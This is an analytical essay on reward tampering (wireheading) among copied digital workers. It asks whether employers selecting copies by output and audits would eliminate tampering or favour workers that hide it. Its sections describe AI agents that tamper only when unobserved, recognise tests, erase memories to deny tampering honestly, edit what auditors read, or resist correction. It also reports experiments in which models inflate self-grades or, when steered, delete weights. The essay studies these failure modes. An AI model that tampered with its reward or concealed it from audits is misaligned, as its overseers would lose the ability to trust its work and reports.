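# Selection for appearing not to wirehead among copied digital workers

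## Copied digital workers and what wireheading would mean for them

Selection for appearing not to wirehead might occur in an economy whose workers run as software. Such a worker could wirehead, meaning edit itself to trigger its own reward directly instead of earning it through work. Its employer would decide how many copies of it to run, based only on its output and the results of inspections. Because neither measures wireheading directly, the employer's choices might remove wireheading from the workforce, favour workers that hide it, or do both.

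A digital worker is a mind that runs as software, does paid work, and can be copied. It might be an AI or a brain emulation, which is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The nearest existing case is AI companies running many copies of one trained model and selling the work, but these models ordinarily receive reward only during training. Claims about workers that receive reward while working are therefore inferred from theory and from experiments on other systems, including animals.

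### Saved states and the copying decision

A digital worker is software, so anyone with its file and a free machine can copy it exactly. A saved state is a stored snapshot of a digital worker from which any number of copies can start. The copies begin with the same memories and habits, then diverge. An employer could pay to train one worker, save it on a good day and start a thousand copies the next morning. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, also discuss turnover. An owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully grown copy of the newest edition, whereas a human replacement takes nine months to be born and must then grow up. They expect economic pressure on owners to frequently erase minds that earn less than newer ones could on the same hardware.

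The fullest account of such an economy is the scenario in Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which assumes that brain emulations are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then works out the consequences with standard economics. In this scenario, once emulations of about a thousand people compete for jobs and about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available, nearly all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware they run on. Most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive originals. Emulations can afford to store an archive copy every five minutes of their own time, and short-lived copies do most of the work, many of them on tasks that take about an hour.

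One of these assumptions has not held up. Hanson supposed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but AI has since gone far ahead of brain emulation. The argument about copying still applies, because *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) extends it to any intelligent program that could substitute for human labour. The argument depends much more on the assumption of free markets. Hanson allows that strong global coordination could regulate copying, though this would require heavy surveillance. A regulator's rules would then do much to shape the workers.

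Where markets are free, selection happens through the choice of which saved state to run more of, which may be made by an employer, an owner or a firm that sells copies. Employers don't control which people are born, but a digital worker exists only because somebody chose to start it. Small preferences compound over repeated rounds of copying. Suppose two saved states begin with equal numbers of copies, and each copy of one leads on average to 5 per cent more new copies per round than each copy of the other. After a hundred rounds, the favoured lineage, meaning all the copies that descend from one saved state, outnumbers its rival by about 131 to 1. With rounds of a day, that takes a little over three months. A worker's fitness is the expected number of further copies made of it, relative to its rivals, and its merits affect that number only so far as the people who order copies can see them.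 Hanson (1994) made the general point early, in *If Uploads Come First*, that fast and cheap replication could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again.

### From the electrode to the delusion box

The word wireheading comes from science fiction, but the effect behind it was discovered at McGill University in late 1953. James Olds, a psychologist still learning the surgical techniques, was stimulating a rat's brain through an electrode that had missed its target. He gave the rat a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect as a form of reward in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

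Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account of the early tests. The experimenters kept a rat without food for 24 hours, then put it in a T-shaped runway with mash in both arms and brain stimulation available halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point, stopped there and never went on to the food. A rat with a lever that delivered the current pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The strength of the effect varied with the site stimulated. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan report, gives 10,000 presses an hour for the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and about 500 for parts of the olfactory cortex.

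Olds discovered all this because an electrode missed its target. More than half of the electrodes that experimenters placed at random in the rat's olfactory cortex were rewarding, and the rewarding regions together made up almost a third of its brain. Experimenters could therefore trigger reward without understanding how the brain worked. Hanson's scenario for emulations assumes that brains remain poorly understood and that engineers can make only a limited set of useful changes to them. Turning up the reward could well be one of the easy changes, available long before anyone knows how to make an emulation cleverer.

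The rat experiments also gave wireheading its reputation for being self-destructive. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats pressing the lever for 24 hours or more, until they collapse from exhaustion. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* cites studies in which rats chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation, but it also reports an experiment in which rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks without having to work for it. These rats lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight. The comparison is loose because a lever delivers short bursts rather than continuous current, but it suggests that the pressing caused much of the harm. A digital worker that altered its reward with a single edit would not have to keep pressing a lever, and some tampering might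 leave its output intact.

Reward in this sense doesn't have to mean pleasure either. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes thirty years of animal results in which "wanting" a thing and "liking" it can occur separately. Whether a tampering worker would enjoy its condition is a separate question from whether it would keep itself in that condition.

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, extended the idea to any agent, with or without a brain. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a small program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. Observations pass through unchanged unless the agent programs the box to alter them. If the observations include a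 reward between 0 and 1, the agent can program the box to always report 1.

Ring and Orseau also work out how sure such an agent must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let p be that probability and m the average reward the agent expects if it carries on without the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pm + (1 − p), which generously assumes full reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once p exceeds 1/(2 − m). This threshold rises with m, so on this estimate a worker who is already doing well needs to be surer that the box exists. An agent that expects half the possible reward from honest effort will use the box no later than when it is two-thirds sure of it, and one that expects nine-tenths will do so no later than at about 91 per cent.

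*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) distinguishes between an inner reward and an observed reward. A judge issues the inner reward based on the true state of the world. The agent receives only the observed reward, which is the inner reward after a self-delusion function has acted on it. The function leaves the reward unchanged if the sensor is intact, but if a chess program has rewired its own sensor, the function returns 1 whether the program wins or loses.

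### Tampering with the reward and hacking the measure

For a digital worker, reward tampering means changing its own reward signal, or the inputs that set it, so that reward no longer depends on the work. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an agent rewriting the function that computes its reward and an agent feeding that function false information. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

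Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used by an employer or trainer without doing the intended task. Ring and Orseau mention a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns to drive in circles, which satisfies both conditions. Its sensors work and its reward function runs as written, but the designers chose a poor measure of exploration.

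The border between gaming a reward and tampering with it is not sharp, and Everitt and colleagues class feeding in false inputs as a kind of gaming. The distinction is easier to see in a job than in a training run. When a company trains an AI by reinforcement learning, the trainer's score is the reward, so fooling the trainer raises the reward. For a digital employee, the employer's measure of its output and its own internal reward might be separate numbers. A bookkeeper that closes difficult invoices without checking them is hacking the employer's measure, possibly without ever touching its own reward. If it instead sets its reward to the maximum, it has tampered, even though every figure it hands in may still be correct.

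### Which agents would tamper

An agent that can tamper with its reward may have no reason to do so. Everitt and Hutter show this by comparing the formulas that two kinds of agent use to rank actions. A reinforcement-learning agent ranks actions by the reward it expects to observe. A utility agent ranks them by how good the resulting states of the world are, using a fixed function of those states that does not include observed reward. Suppose the bookkeeper can reconcile 80 per cent of its accounts by working normally, for a reward of 0.8, or can fix its reward at 1 and reconcile only 60 per cent. The reinforcement-learning agent tampers because a reward of 1 is higher than 0.8. The utility agent, if it values reconciled accounts, keeps working normally because that reconciles more of them.

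Giving the agent a goal isn't enough to keep it from using the delusion box, however. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the box too, because they define its goal in terms of what it observes, and it can manufacture the observations. Their prediction-seeking agent uses the box to give itself inputs that are easy to predict. Of the four types they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, since inputs it made itself would teach it nothing about the more complicated world outside. A worker that wants its ledger to look balanced, rather than be balanced, is in the same position as the goal-seeking agent.

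A mind that can edit itself could also adopt a goal that every outcome satisfies. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this from wireheading and proves results about three types of agent that can do it. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will hold then, so its best move is to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. A realistic agent foresees how an edit would change its later behaviour and judges the result by its current goals. If it wants to win at chess, it keeps that goal because it expects that a future self content with any result would win fewer games. An ignorant agent does not foresee how the edit would change its behaviour and may make it by accident.

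The guarantee for the realistic agent covers changes to the agent's goals but not changes to the information those goals take as input, which is what the delusion box alters. It also permits any edit that leaves later behaviour just as good by the agent's present goals. A drawback is that if the designers gave the agent the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct them.

Humans, and so presumably their emulations, don't fit neatly into either type. Everitt and Hutter compare their two agents to the possible responses to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, while a utility agent would decline. People give both answers, and some who would decline the machine still take drugs. A workforce copied from many originals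 would probably contain both dispositions in varying strengths.

Tampering with its reward may also lead an agent to focus on survival. Ring and Orseau consider a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box, in a world that can rewrite the agent's code. Once the agent has used the box to maximize its reward, only a change to its code can lower that reward, so they argue that it will behave exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It may still be able to protect itself, because it can falsify only the reward and continue to observe everything else. Their argument covers a special case in which the agent's code can only be replaced by a simple program that always does the same thing. In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues mention a milder outcome, in which the agent no longer cares whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open which conditions lead to each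 outcome. If the survival argument did hold for digital workers, a worker that tampered with its reward would have a strong interest in how its employer decided which workers to copy.

### Selection among copies

Selection can act on tampering even if no worker thinks about its own survival and nobody involved knows that tampering exists. It needs only variation among the workers, copies that inherit the variation, and a difference in how often the variants are copied. The variation could come from scanning different people's brains, from deliberate tweaks, or from accidents like those that happen to the ignorant agent. The difference in copying comes from the decision about which workers to copy.

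An exact copy inherits only what was in the saved state. Suppose an employer replaces each worker after a short time with a fresh copy of the same saved state, as Carl Shulman proposes in a passage quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs*. If a worker begins tampering after it starts running, later copies don't inherit that edit. But if the saved state already contained a readiness to tamper, every fresh copy starts with it, and the same edit keeps recurring. Selection among saved states acts on such dispositions and on edits a worker made before its state was saved.

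The employer can observe a worker's output and the results of any audit. An audit is any check for tampering other than measuring output, such as a staged test, an interview, or a reading of the worker's internal state. Because the worker is software, the employer can inspect its complete file, but may still not know what the file means. Everitt and Hutter remark that it is hard to extract an agent's belief about whether it has modified its own sensors when its internal representation is opaque, as in a neural network. An emulated brain would hardly be easier to read. The employer therefore chooses workers based on signs of tampering, some of which are weak.

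Fitness is relative, so a claim about which workers such an employer favours can't be checked unless it specifies which other workers they are compared with. A worker that tampers and hides it may do very well against one that tampers openly, because audits will usually catch the open tamperer first. The same worker may do badly against one that never tampers, if the tampering or the hiding takes effort that could have gone into the work. The claim that selection rewards concealment may therefore be right about the first comparison and wrong about the second.

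## Kinds of reward tampering by how much they show at work

An employer who chooses workers by output and audits can select against tampering only if it affects output or shows up in an audit. The share of a worker's output lost to tampering is s. A bookkeeper that reconciled 100 accounts a day before it began tampering and now reconciles 97 has an s of 0.03. Tampering is open if an ordinary audit usually detects it, and concealed otherwise, whatever the reason.

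Let d_O be the chance that an audit flags an open tamperer, d_K the chance that it flags a concealed one, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a worker that has never tampered. For example, an audit might have d_O = 0.8, d_K = 0.1 and f = 0.05. If d_K falls to f, a flag no longer helps to tell concealed tamperers from workers that have never tampered. d_K could fall below f if tamperers prepare for audits and honest workers don't. All three figures depend on the method of inspection, since an engineer who reads the worker's settings may easily see an edit that no interview would reveal.

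Everitt and colleagues instead sort tampering by mechanism. They describe agents that rewrite their reward function and agents that influence how people train or update it, which they call feedback tampering. An engineer needs to know the mechanism to block it. An employer can infer much less from it about the consequences, because a worker could use either method and then become idle or keep working hard.

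| Worker | Output lost | What an audit is likely to find |
|---|---|---|
| Stops working | Almost all | The tampering, though the missing output shows first |
| Tampers off shift | Little, unless the effects last into the next shift | Nothing in working hours, more in a record of its free time |
| Works in order to keep running | Little or none | An edited reward, if the auditor can read it |
| Waits until somebody has hired or copied it | None before then | Nothing before then, because it has not yet tampered |
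| Abstains under inspection | As much as the employer will tolerate | Nothing in a test that it recognises |

### From idleness to abstention

Nobody has observed any of these workers, but some existing systems partly resemble them. The worker that stops working is the traditional picture of wireheading. Koene, in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues for brain emulation but warns that a mind without a fixed purpose rooted in its drives may turn nihilistic, with results including "catatonic passivity" and defeat by competitors whose rewards are tied to survival. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, write that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop using it.

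In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let small language models grade their own answers and used the grades as the reward in training. Llama-3.1-8B, writing one-sentence news summaries, soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1. Its summaries scored about 0.05 on an external measure, compared with about 0.20 when that measure set the reward. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades, but it still got about three-quarters of the answers right on simple arithmetic. A model's access to its own reward therefore doesn't determine how much its work will suffer. Because the tasks were different, these results don't show how much of the difference was due to the model.

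A worker that tampers off shift loses little output if it can stop when the shift begins. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), who wants to rehabilitate wireheading, reports in *Wireheading Done Right* that people with a stimulating electrode feel compelled to use it when they are suffering, but can leave the button alone and do other things when they already feel good. Off-shift tampering may still affect work the next day. The pleasure of many drugs weakens with use, and withdrawal brings on the opposite mood, while direct stimulation seems to avoid both problems. An emulation that copied the effects of a drug might therefore arrive at work depressed, but copying the effects of an electrode might avoid this. Off-shift tampering is mainly a concern with long-lived workers, since a copy that runs for an hour to do one task has no free time.

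Other workers might keep working hard because they have tampered with their reward. A worker with its reward fixed at the maximum still needs hardware that somebody has to pay for. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could even require control over all existing infrastructure. For a worker with no hope of gaining that control, doing its job is the obvious way to keep running.

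Africa and Ting's proof helps to show when this motive would work. They prove that if honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and tampering always earns 1, an agent gains at least 1 − r by tampering at any given step. The proof assumes that the agent can tamper in every state, but a deleted worker can't tamper. Suppose a worker values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the previous period's, and the employer deletes idle workers with a probability of one half per period. An honest worker that earns 0.8 per period can expect a total value of 80. A tamperer that keeps working can expect 100 if nobody catches it, while one that stops working can expect only about 2. If the worker cares only about the present period, both tamperers get 1, so it has no reason to keep working. An industrious tamperer therefore has to care about its future, which would also give it a reason to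 hide its tampering.

A worker could also put off tampering until somebody has hired or copied it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a test that would catch some workers that are too impatient to wait. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated environment, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its present reward should accept, even if it knows the developers may then refuse to deploy it, while one that wants above all to remain in use should decline. These are predictions about idealized cases, and Redwood Research warns that an AI may not believe the offer.

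Tampering that starts only later is a particular problem for a buyer of copies. An audit of the saved state can find no tampering because none has happened yet, but every copy inherits the readiness to tamper. A worker can have this clean record without planning to wait, if it gets access to its own settings only when it starts a job.

In conditional tampering, a worker tampers with its reward except when it judges that it is being inspected. Unlike a worker that waits for a contract, it may start and stop tampering many times in one day. To avoid detection, it must leave no traces and reliably recognise tests, which existing AI systems can sometimes do. A staged test may find nothing wrong even when a continuous record of the reward signal shows the signal jumping to its maximum whenever the inspector leaves.

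### A better mood or an absence of pain

Some edits make a worker feel better without making its reward independent of its work. Gómez-Emilsson proposes a life that always stays above the neutral point but moves between pleasant states. He distinguishes fast euphoria (similar to the effect of a stimulant), slow euphoria (closer to deep relaxation) and spiritual euphoria. Each would temporarily dull the response to itself and make another easier to reach. His two imaginary wireheads work at full capacity in the morning, are creative in the afternoon and relax completely at night. He designed the scheme to keep them employable because he expects economic competition to eliminate wireheads who get stuck in one kind of euphoria, unless that euphoria happens to give them marketable skills.

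Whether a raised mood counts as tampering depends on whether success still feels better than failure. Suppose a worker's reward runs from 0 to 1, and it gets 0.8 for a job done well and 0.3 for a job done badly. If it adds 0.1 to everything, the rewards become 0.9 and 0.4, and the difference that motivates good work is intact. If it adds 0.6, success is capped at 1 and failure brings 0.9, so most of the difference is gone. If it adds 0.7, both bring 1, and the worker has tampered in the full sense. A bonus that follows a daily timetable, as in Gómez-Emilsson's scheme, can also shrink the difference at the hours when the bonus is largest. Even a small constant bonus makes every extra hour of existence more attractive, which gives the worker a stronger interest in staying switched on.

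Some evidence from existing models suggests that a better mood need not harm performance. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes texts and images optimised so that models strongly prefer them, which it calls euphorics. These raised the models' functional wellbeing, or how much they behave as if things are going well for them, without hurting their capabilities. Because people supplied these inputs, the result doesn't show how often a model would choose to use them during a job. But the attraction could be strong, since models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life in contrived comparisons.

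A worker might instead remove only its pain. If the pain has nothing to do with the job, like a headache, removing it isn't reward tampering. If the worker feels pain when it makes a mistake, removing that pain changes its judgement in a way that an employer might at first welcome. Suppose a bookkeeper feels +0.5 for a correct entry, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for referring the invoice to a colleague. It will make an entry only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the entry is correct. Once it can no longer feel anything below 0, it will make every entry, however unsure it is. An employer that counts entries will see output rise, and s will look negative until the errors are discovered.

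Digital workers may also be more tempted to remove a bad state than to add a good one. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested this with steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They built the pattern from the difference between passages about pleasant and unpleasant mental states. The model, OLMo-2-32B, had one tool that applied the steering and another that cleared it, but nobody told it what the steering did. It cleared full-strength negative steering on about 35 per cent of turns, half-strength negative steering on about 21 per cent, positive steering on 4 to 5 per cent and random patterns on about 7 per cent. It gave itself full-strength positive steering in 13.5 per cent of conversations, not significantly more than the 10 per cent in which it used the tool when it had no earlier steering to go by.

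The experimenters had imposed the bad state and it had no connection with a task, so this was not tampering in the sense used for digital workers. It does suggest that an employer who checks only for pleasure-seeking may be looking for the rarer kind of edit. The result comes from a single model, though, and pain-like states in models do not always lead to attempts at escape. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pattern specific to pain in 25 models and added it to several of them. With this steering, fine-tuned models pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, against 0 to 5 per cent without it. They did so even when the button gave them nothing in return, so the researchers think the pattern mostly disrupts the avoidance of harm. The largest steered model answered factual questions about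 as accurately as before (69 per cent correct against 68.5), so an employer who measured only that accuracy would have missed the change.

### Divided minds and missing memories

In an online discussion of emulation societies, someone suggested that the law might allow the deletion of any emulation too absorbed in wireheading to answer a simple question in time. Others replied that an emulation could pass every such test by splitting itself in two, with a small part that answers questions and a large part that enjoys the reward. The small part might even be a narrow program.

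A worker divided into a part that works and a part that enjoys itself would do badly if the employer measures output per unit of hardware. If the enjoying part takes up nine-tenths of the processing, s is 0.9, even if the worker's answers are quick and sensible. The division therefore has little effect on measured output only if the employer doesn't pay for the hardware or the enjoying part is very small. A divided worker may also not last. An employer who discovers which part does the work can save that part and copy it alone. As a participant in the discussion pointed out, the working part could also realize it doesn't need the other part and delete it. Either way, the lineage would continue as ordinary workers with rewards that haven't been tampered with.

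A worker that has tampered and then erased its memory of it is harder to deal with, because it can sincerely deny the tampering. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes the lie shows none of the usual signs of lying, avoids the mental effort of keeping a story straight, and may get a lighter punishment if the deception is discovered. They propose that the mind does this by keeping some memories and attitudes conscious and others unconscious.

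*The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2010) reviews a range of false beliefs that evolution might have favoured, but concludes that only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, were adaptive in themselves. Whether evolution favours self-deception matters less for a digital worker, because it could delete a memory directly. It would also lose less by forgetting. A person who hides the truth from themselves may need it later, for instance to find stolen money, but an altered reward signal keeps delivering reward whether or not the worker remembers altering it.

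This counts as concealed tampering if an audit catches it less often, whether or not the worker is sincere. In practice, an interview and a reading of the worker's internal state could give opposite results. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found this mismatch in models that had no part in creating the state they failed to report. He added the pain pattern from Tagliabue and colleagues to three open models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Yet a simple statistical classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

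For that state, an interview was almost useless as an audit, while an internal reading was almost perfect. But Ferrara knew when the pain pattern was present and trained the classifier on labelled examples. An employer would first need known cases of tampering to train on, and workers that have forgotten their tampering can't report it.

### The wireheader that mostly does its job

The classification so far covers what a worker has done, but a worker may also be disposed to tamper without ever having had the chance. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) predict an AI's motivations from which ones lead to behaviour that gets those same motivations selected. A footnote describes the "wireheader", an AI that cares about certain patterns of its own internal activity. Training has tied these patterns to the things that get an AI selected,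 much as evolution tied happiness to things that helped human ancestors reproduce. In most situations the wireheader therefore behaves like an AI that seeks selection directly, but unlike that AI, it would enter the experience machine if offered the chance.

Another of their examples shows why the opportunity to tamper matters. Imagine an AI that wants a high number in the log file where its trainers record its reward. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests that determine the number, and training will reinforce it. If it can edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, editing takes time and doesn't help it in selection. The same holds for a wireheader at work. While its settings are locked, it may be an excellent employee with an s of 0. Once it can change them, it might become any of the workers in the table, depending on how far ahead it looks and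 how well it understands the audits. An employer who copies it because of its good record under locked settings learns little about what the copies will do when they can change those settings.

Berg and Kaiser provide some evidence that training can tie internal signals to choices in this way. They had models write about two places with meaningless names and kept the text identical across conditions. They steered a model only while it processed the passages about one place, and stopped before it chose between the two. In five of seven models, positive steering reliably moved the choice towards that place and negative steering moved it away. In the OLMo family, the effect was nearly absent after the first stage of training and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on preferences between answers. The pattern for good and bad states existed before this preference training, which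 seems to have linked it to choice.

That doesn't show that the models care about their own states, because steering moved their choices by about as much when the passages described somebody else's visit. The models seem to have treated the good or bad state as a property of the place, not as the private signal that a wireheader pursues. OLMo's lack of interest in giving itself positive steering is also evidence that it isn't a wireheader.

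### Hiding by accident and on purpose

A model can conceal its state without intending to. Ferrara's models did not report a state that someone else had induced, and training on suitable examples taught the smaller ones to report it. Similarly, in one condition of Africa and Ting's experiment, the models graded their own summaries but the grades had no effect on the reward. Their grades still exceeded the external scores by about 0.55 on average, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Much of the exaggeration was overconfidence, and someone reading a single inflated grade could not have told whether it came from overconfidence or from the reward.

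A worker that deliberately hides its tampering loses an extra share c of its output, which a worker whose tampering happens to be inconspicuous keeps. But the employer sees only the total loss. Suppose one bookkeeper loses 5 per cent of its output through tampering and escapes notice because its edit sits in a part of memory that auditors never read. Another loses 3 per cent through tampering and 2 per cent through hiding its edit in the same place. Both deliver 95 per cent of a full day's work. If an audit flags each with a probability of 0.1, an employer who decides by output and audits will copy them equally often. The bookkeepers' motives could affect that decision only by changing their output or their chance of being flagged.

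If the auditors begin to read that part of memory, they will catch the bookkeeper that hid its edit by accident, but the one that hid it deliberately may notice the new procedure and move its edit. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that readings of an AI's internal computations could be particularly hard for a schemer to fake, because an AI has no deliberate control over how its thinking looks at that level. They add that unplanned changes might still make such readings misleading. The difficulty of faking them is less reassuring for digital workers, since a worker that can edit its own reward may also be able to edit what the auditors read.

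Over many rounds of copying, accidental hiders can also come to resemble deliberate ones. For example, a thousand tampered workers might have edits in different places, none chosen with auditors in mind. A new audit removes the workers whose edits it can detect, and the employer makes the next thousand copies from the rest. To the auditors, it will look as if the tamperers learned of the new audit and moved their edits, although no worker did either.

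## What selection on output removes and what it leaves

Competition might remove reward tampering even if nobody looks for it. Suppose that tampering lowers a worker's output, that employers can see output, and that they order more copies of more productive workers. Tamperers then leave fewer copies in each round, until none remain.

Tomasik (2014) reasons in the same way about animals. Their reward signals evolved to motivate behaviour that helps them reproduce, so an addict that cares more about the next dose than about food or sex is less likely to leave descendants. Where a drug is common, he expects evolution to favour individuals that don't find it very rewarding. A commenter in the online discussion *Superintelligence 18* similarly predicts that in a competitive enough economy, brain emulations that let luxurious surroundings distract them from work would die out.

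Some experimental evidence supports the premise that tampering lowers output. If the external score in Africa and Ting's experiment counts as output, the Llama model that set its own reward had an s of about 0.75, large enough that an employer could hardly miss it.

Human behaviour is weaker evidence. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler counts drug addicts, forgers and bank robbers as people who go straight for a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They are usually a minority, but he attributes this to countermeasures such as police surveillance, so their small numbers don't show what competition alone could do. He also points out that heroin addicts need money for the next dose, which keeps them active.

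### Bankruptcy as a backstop

The essayist Gwern gives the competition argument a more general basis in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Many systems learn on two levels. A fast inner process follows a signal that is frequent and detailed but may be wrong. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, responds only to the final result and eliminates the inner processes that fail. For example, a company can judge itself by its daily users for years, but eventually it has to make a profit or go bankrupt.

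Gwern's example from AI resembles a decision about which workers to copy. Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. During a match, each agent learned from an internal reward based on points for things like capturing flags. An agent could collect many points while neglecting its team and losing the match, so after each set of matches an outer process replaced weak agents with mutated copies of better ones, judging them only by whether they won. The mutations changed the agents' internal rewards, so rewards that led to defeat tended to disappear. The agents could not edit these rewards themselves, but the experiment shows that selection on results can repair a faulty reward even if nobody works out what is wrong with it.

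On this view, a firm whose workers tamper will lose customers to a firm whose workers don't, even if nobody at either firm has heard of wireheading. But Gwern also explains why bankruptcy is a weak corrective. Firms vary and face selection, but they can't replicate themselves. A successful company's new division may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. Large differences in efficiency between firms therefore persist, and a failing firm may take decades to go bankrupt. Its bankruptcy then gives a single bit of information about millions of decisions.

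Digital workers replicate exactly, so selection among them could be much more effective than selection among their employers. Gwern expects that firms might also begin to evolve as they turn into software. But even with exact replication, selection on output corrects a faulty inner reward only to the extent that the fault reduces output. If workers tamper with their reward without losing any output, their firm makes the same profit as its rivals, and selection does not remove the tampering.

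### How quickly tamperers would disappear

Suppose an employer copies workers in proportion to their output, and a tampered worker gets 1 − s new copies for every one an untampered worker gets. Each round then multiplies the odds of tampering (the number of tampered workers divided by the number of untampered ones) by 1 − s. For tampered workers to fall from 50 per cent of the workforce to 1 per cent, the odds must fall from 1 to 1/99. This takes 7 rounds at s = 0.5, because 0.5⁷ is 1/128. It takes 228 rounds at s = 0.02, and at s = 0 the share of tampered workers never falls.

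Tamperers will not disappear completely if untampered workers keep starting to tamper. Let p be the share of tamperers, and let a share u of the untampered workers start tampering in each round. The level at which p settles follows in two lines:

Average output is 1 − sp, so each round multiplies the untampered share by (1 − u)/(1 − sp).

That share stops changing when 1 − u = 1 − sp, which gives p = u/s.

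With u = 0.1 per cent and s = 2 per cent, the share of the workforce that tampers settles at 5 per cent. If nobody tampers at the start, the share reaches half that level in about 35 rounds. If u is at least as large as s, the whole workforce ends up tampering.

| Output lost through tampering (s) | Rounds for tamperers to fall from 50% to 1%, if no new ones appear | Long-run share of tamperers if u = 0.1% |
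|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 44 | 1% |
| 2% | 228 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 2,296 | 50% |
| 0 | Never | 100% |

Nobody has measured s or u for a digital worker, so the table only illustrates how the long-run share depends on them. Its figures apply only if new tampering gets into the saved states used to make later copies. An employer who keeps returning to one old saved state prevents tampering from accumulating, but loses whatever the workers have learned since.

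When p = u/s, average output is 1 − u whatever the value of s. With u at 0.1 per cent, an employer loses 0.1 per cent of its output whether one worker in 500 tampers or half of them do, because each tamperer loses much less output in the second case. Biologists call the corresponding burden of harmful mutations in a population its mutation load. A firm is unlikely to investigate such a small loss, so tampering could be most common where employers have the least financial reason to look for it.

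### Quotas, teams and tampering that helps

Many employers would not copy workers in proportion to output. A firm with a fixed number of invoices to process may keep every bookkeeper that reconciles at least 95 accounts a day. A bookkeeper that drops from 100 to 97 after tampering will get as many copies as before, but one that drops to 90 will get none, so the quota removes tampering that lowers output below 95 in a single round. If u is again 0.1 per cent, tampering that keeps output at or above the quota would spread from nobody to half the workforce in 693 rounds, which is less than two years if a round lasts a day.

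Under a quota, the most capable workers can tamper the most and still meet it. A bookkeeper capable of 130 accounts a day could lose more than a quarter of its output and still meet a quota of 95. A rival firm that demanded the full 130 would need fewer machines, so competition between firms would put some upward pressure on quotas. But that pressure works through prices and bankruptcies, so it acts more slowly than the decision about which workers to copy.

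Measurement error and teamwork may also prevent employers from seeing who produced what. Gwern suggests that when nobody can easily observe each member's effort, it may be hard to do better than sharing the profits. Suppose one worker in a team of ten tampers and loses 20 per cent of its own output. If the employer could measure that worker alone, such tamperers would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent in 21 rounds. If the employer can measure only the team and copies whole teams, the team's loss is 2 per cent, and teams with a tamperer take 228 rounds to decline by the same amount.

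Some tampering may raise output, at least for a while. Gwern describes how Paul Brand, a doctor who treated leprosy, tried to build a substitute for pain. Gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned patients who could no longer feel an injury. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had immediate benefits. When the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous task and switched it back on. Selection based only on short-term output would have favored the patients who switched it off.

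The bookkeeper that removes the pain of making mistakes would look better in the same way. If its edit raises measured output by 3 per cent and the employer discovers the errors only after 100 rounds, the edit would by then have spread from 1 per cent of the workforce to about 16 per cent. The employer could then correct its measure and start selecting against the edit, but it would have many tamperers to remove. The outcome depends on whether the damage appears before or after the copying decision.

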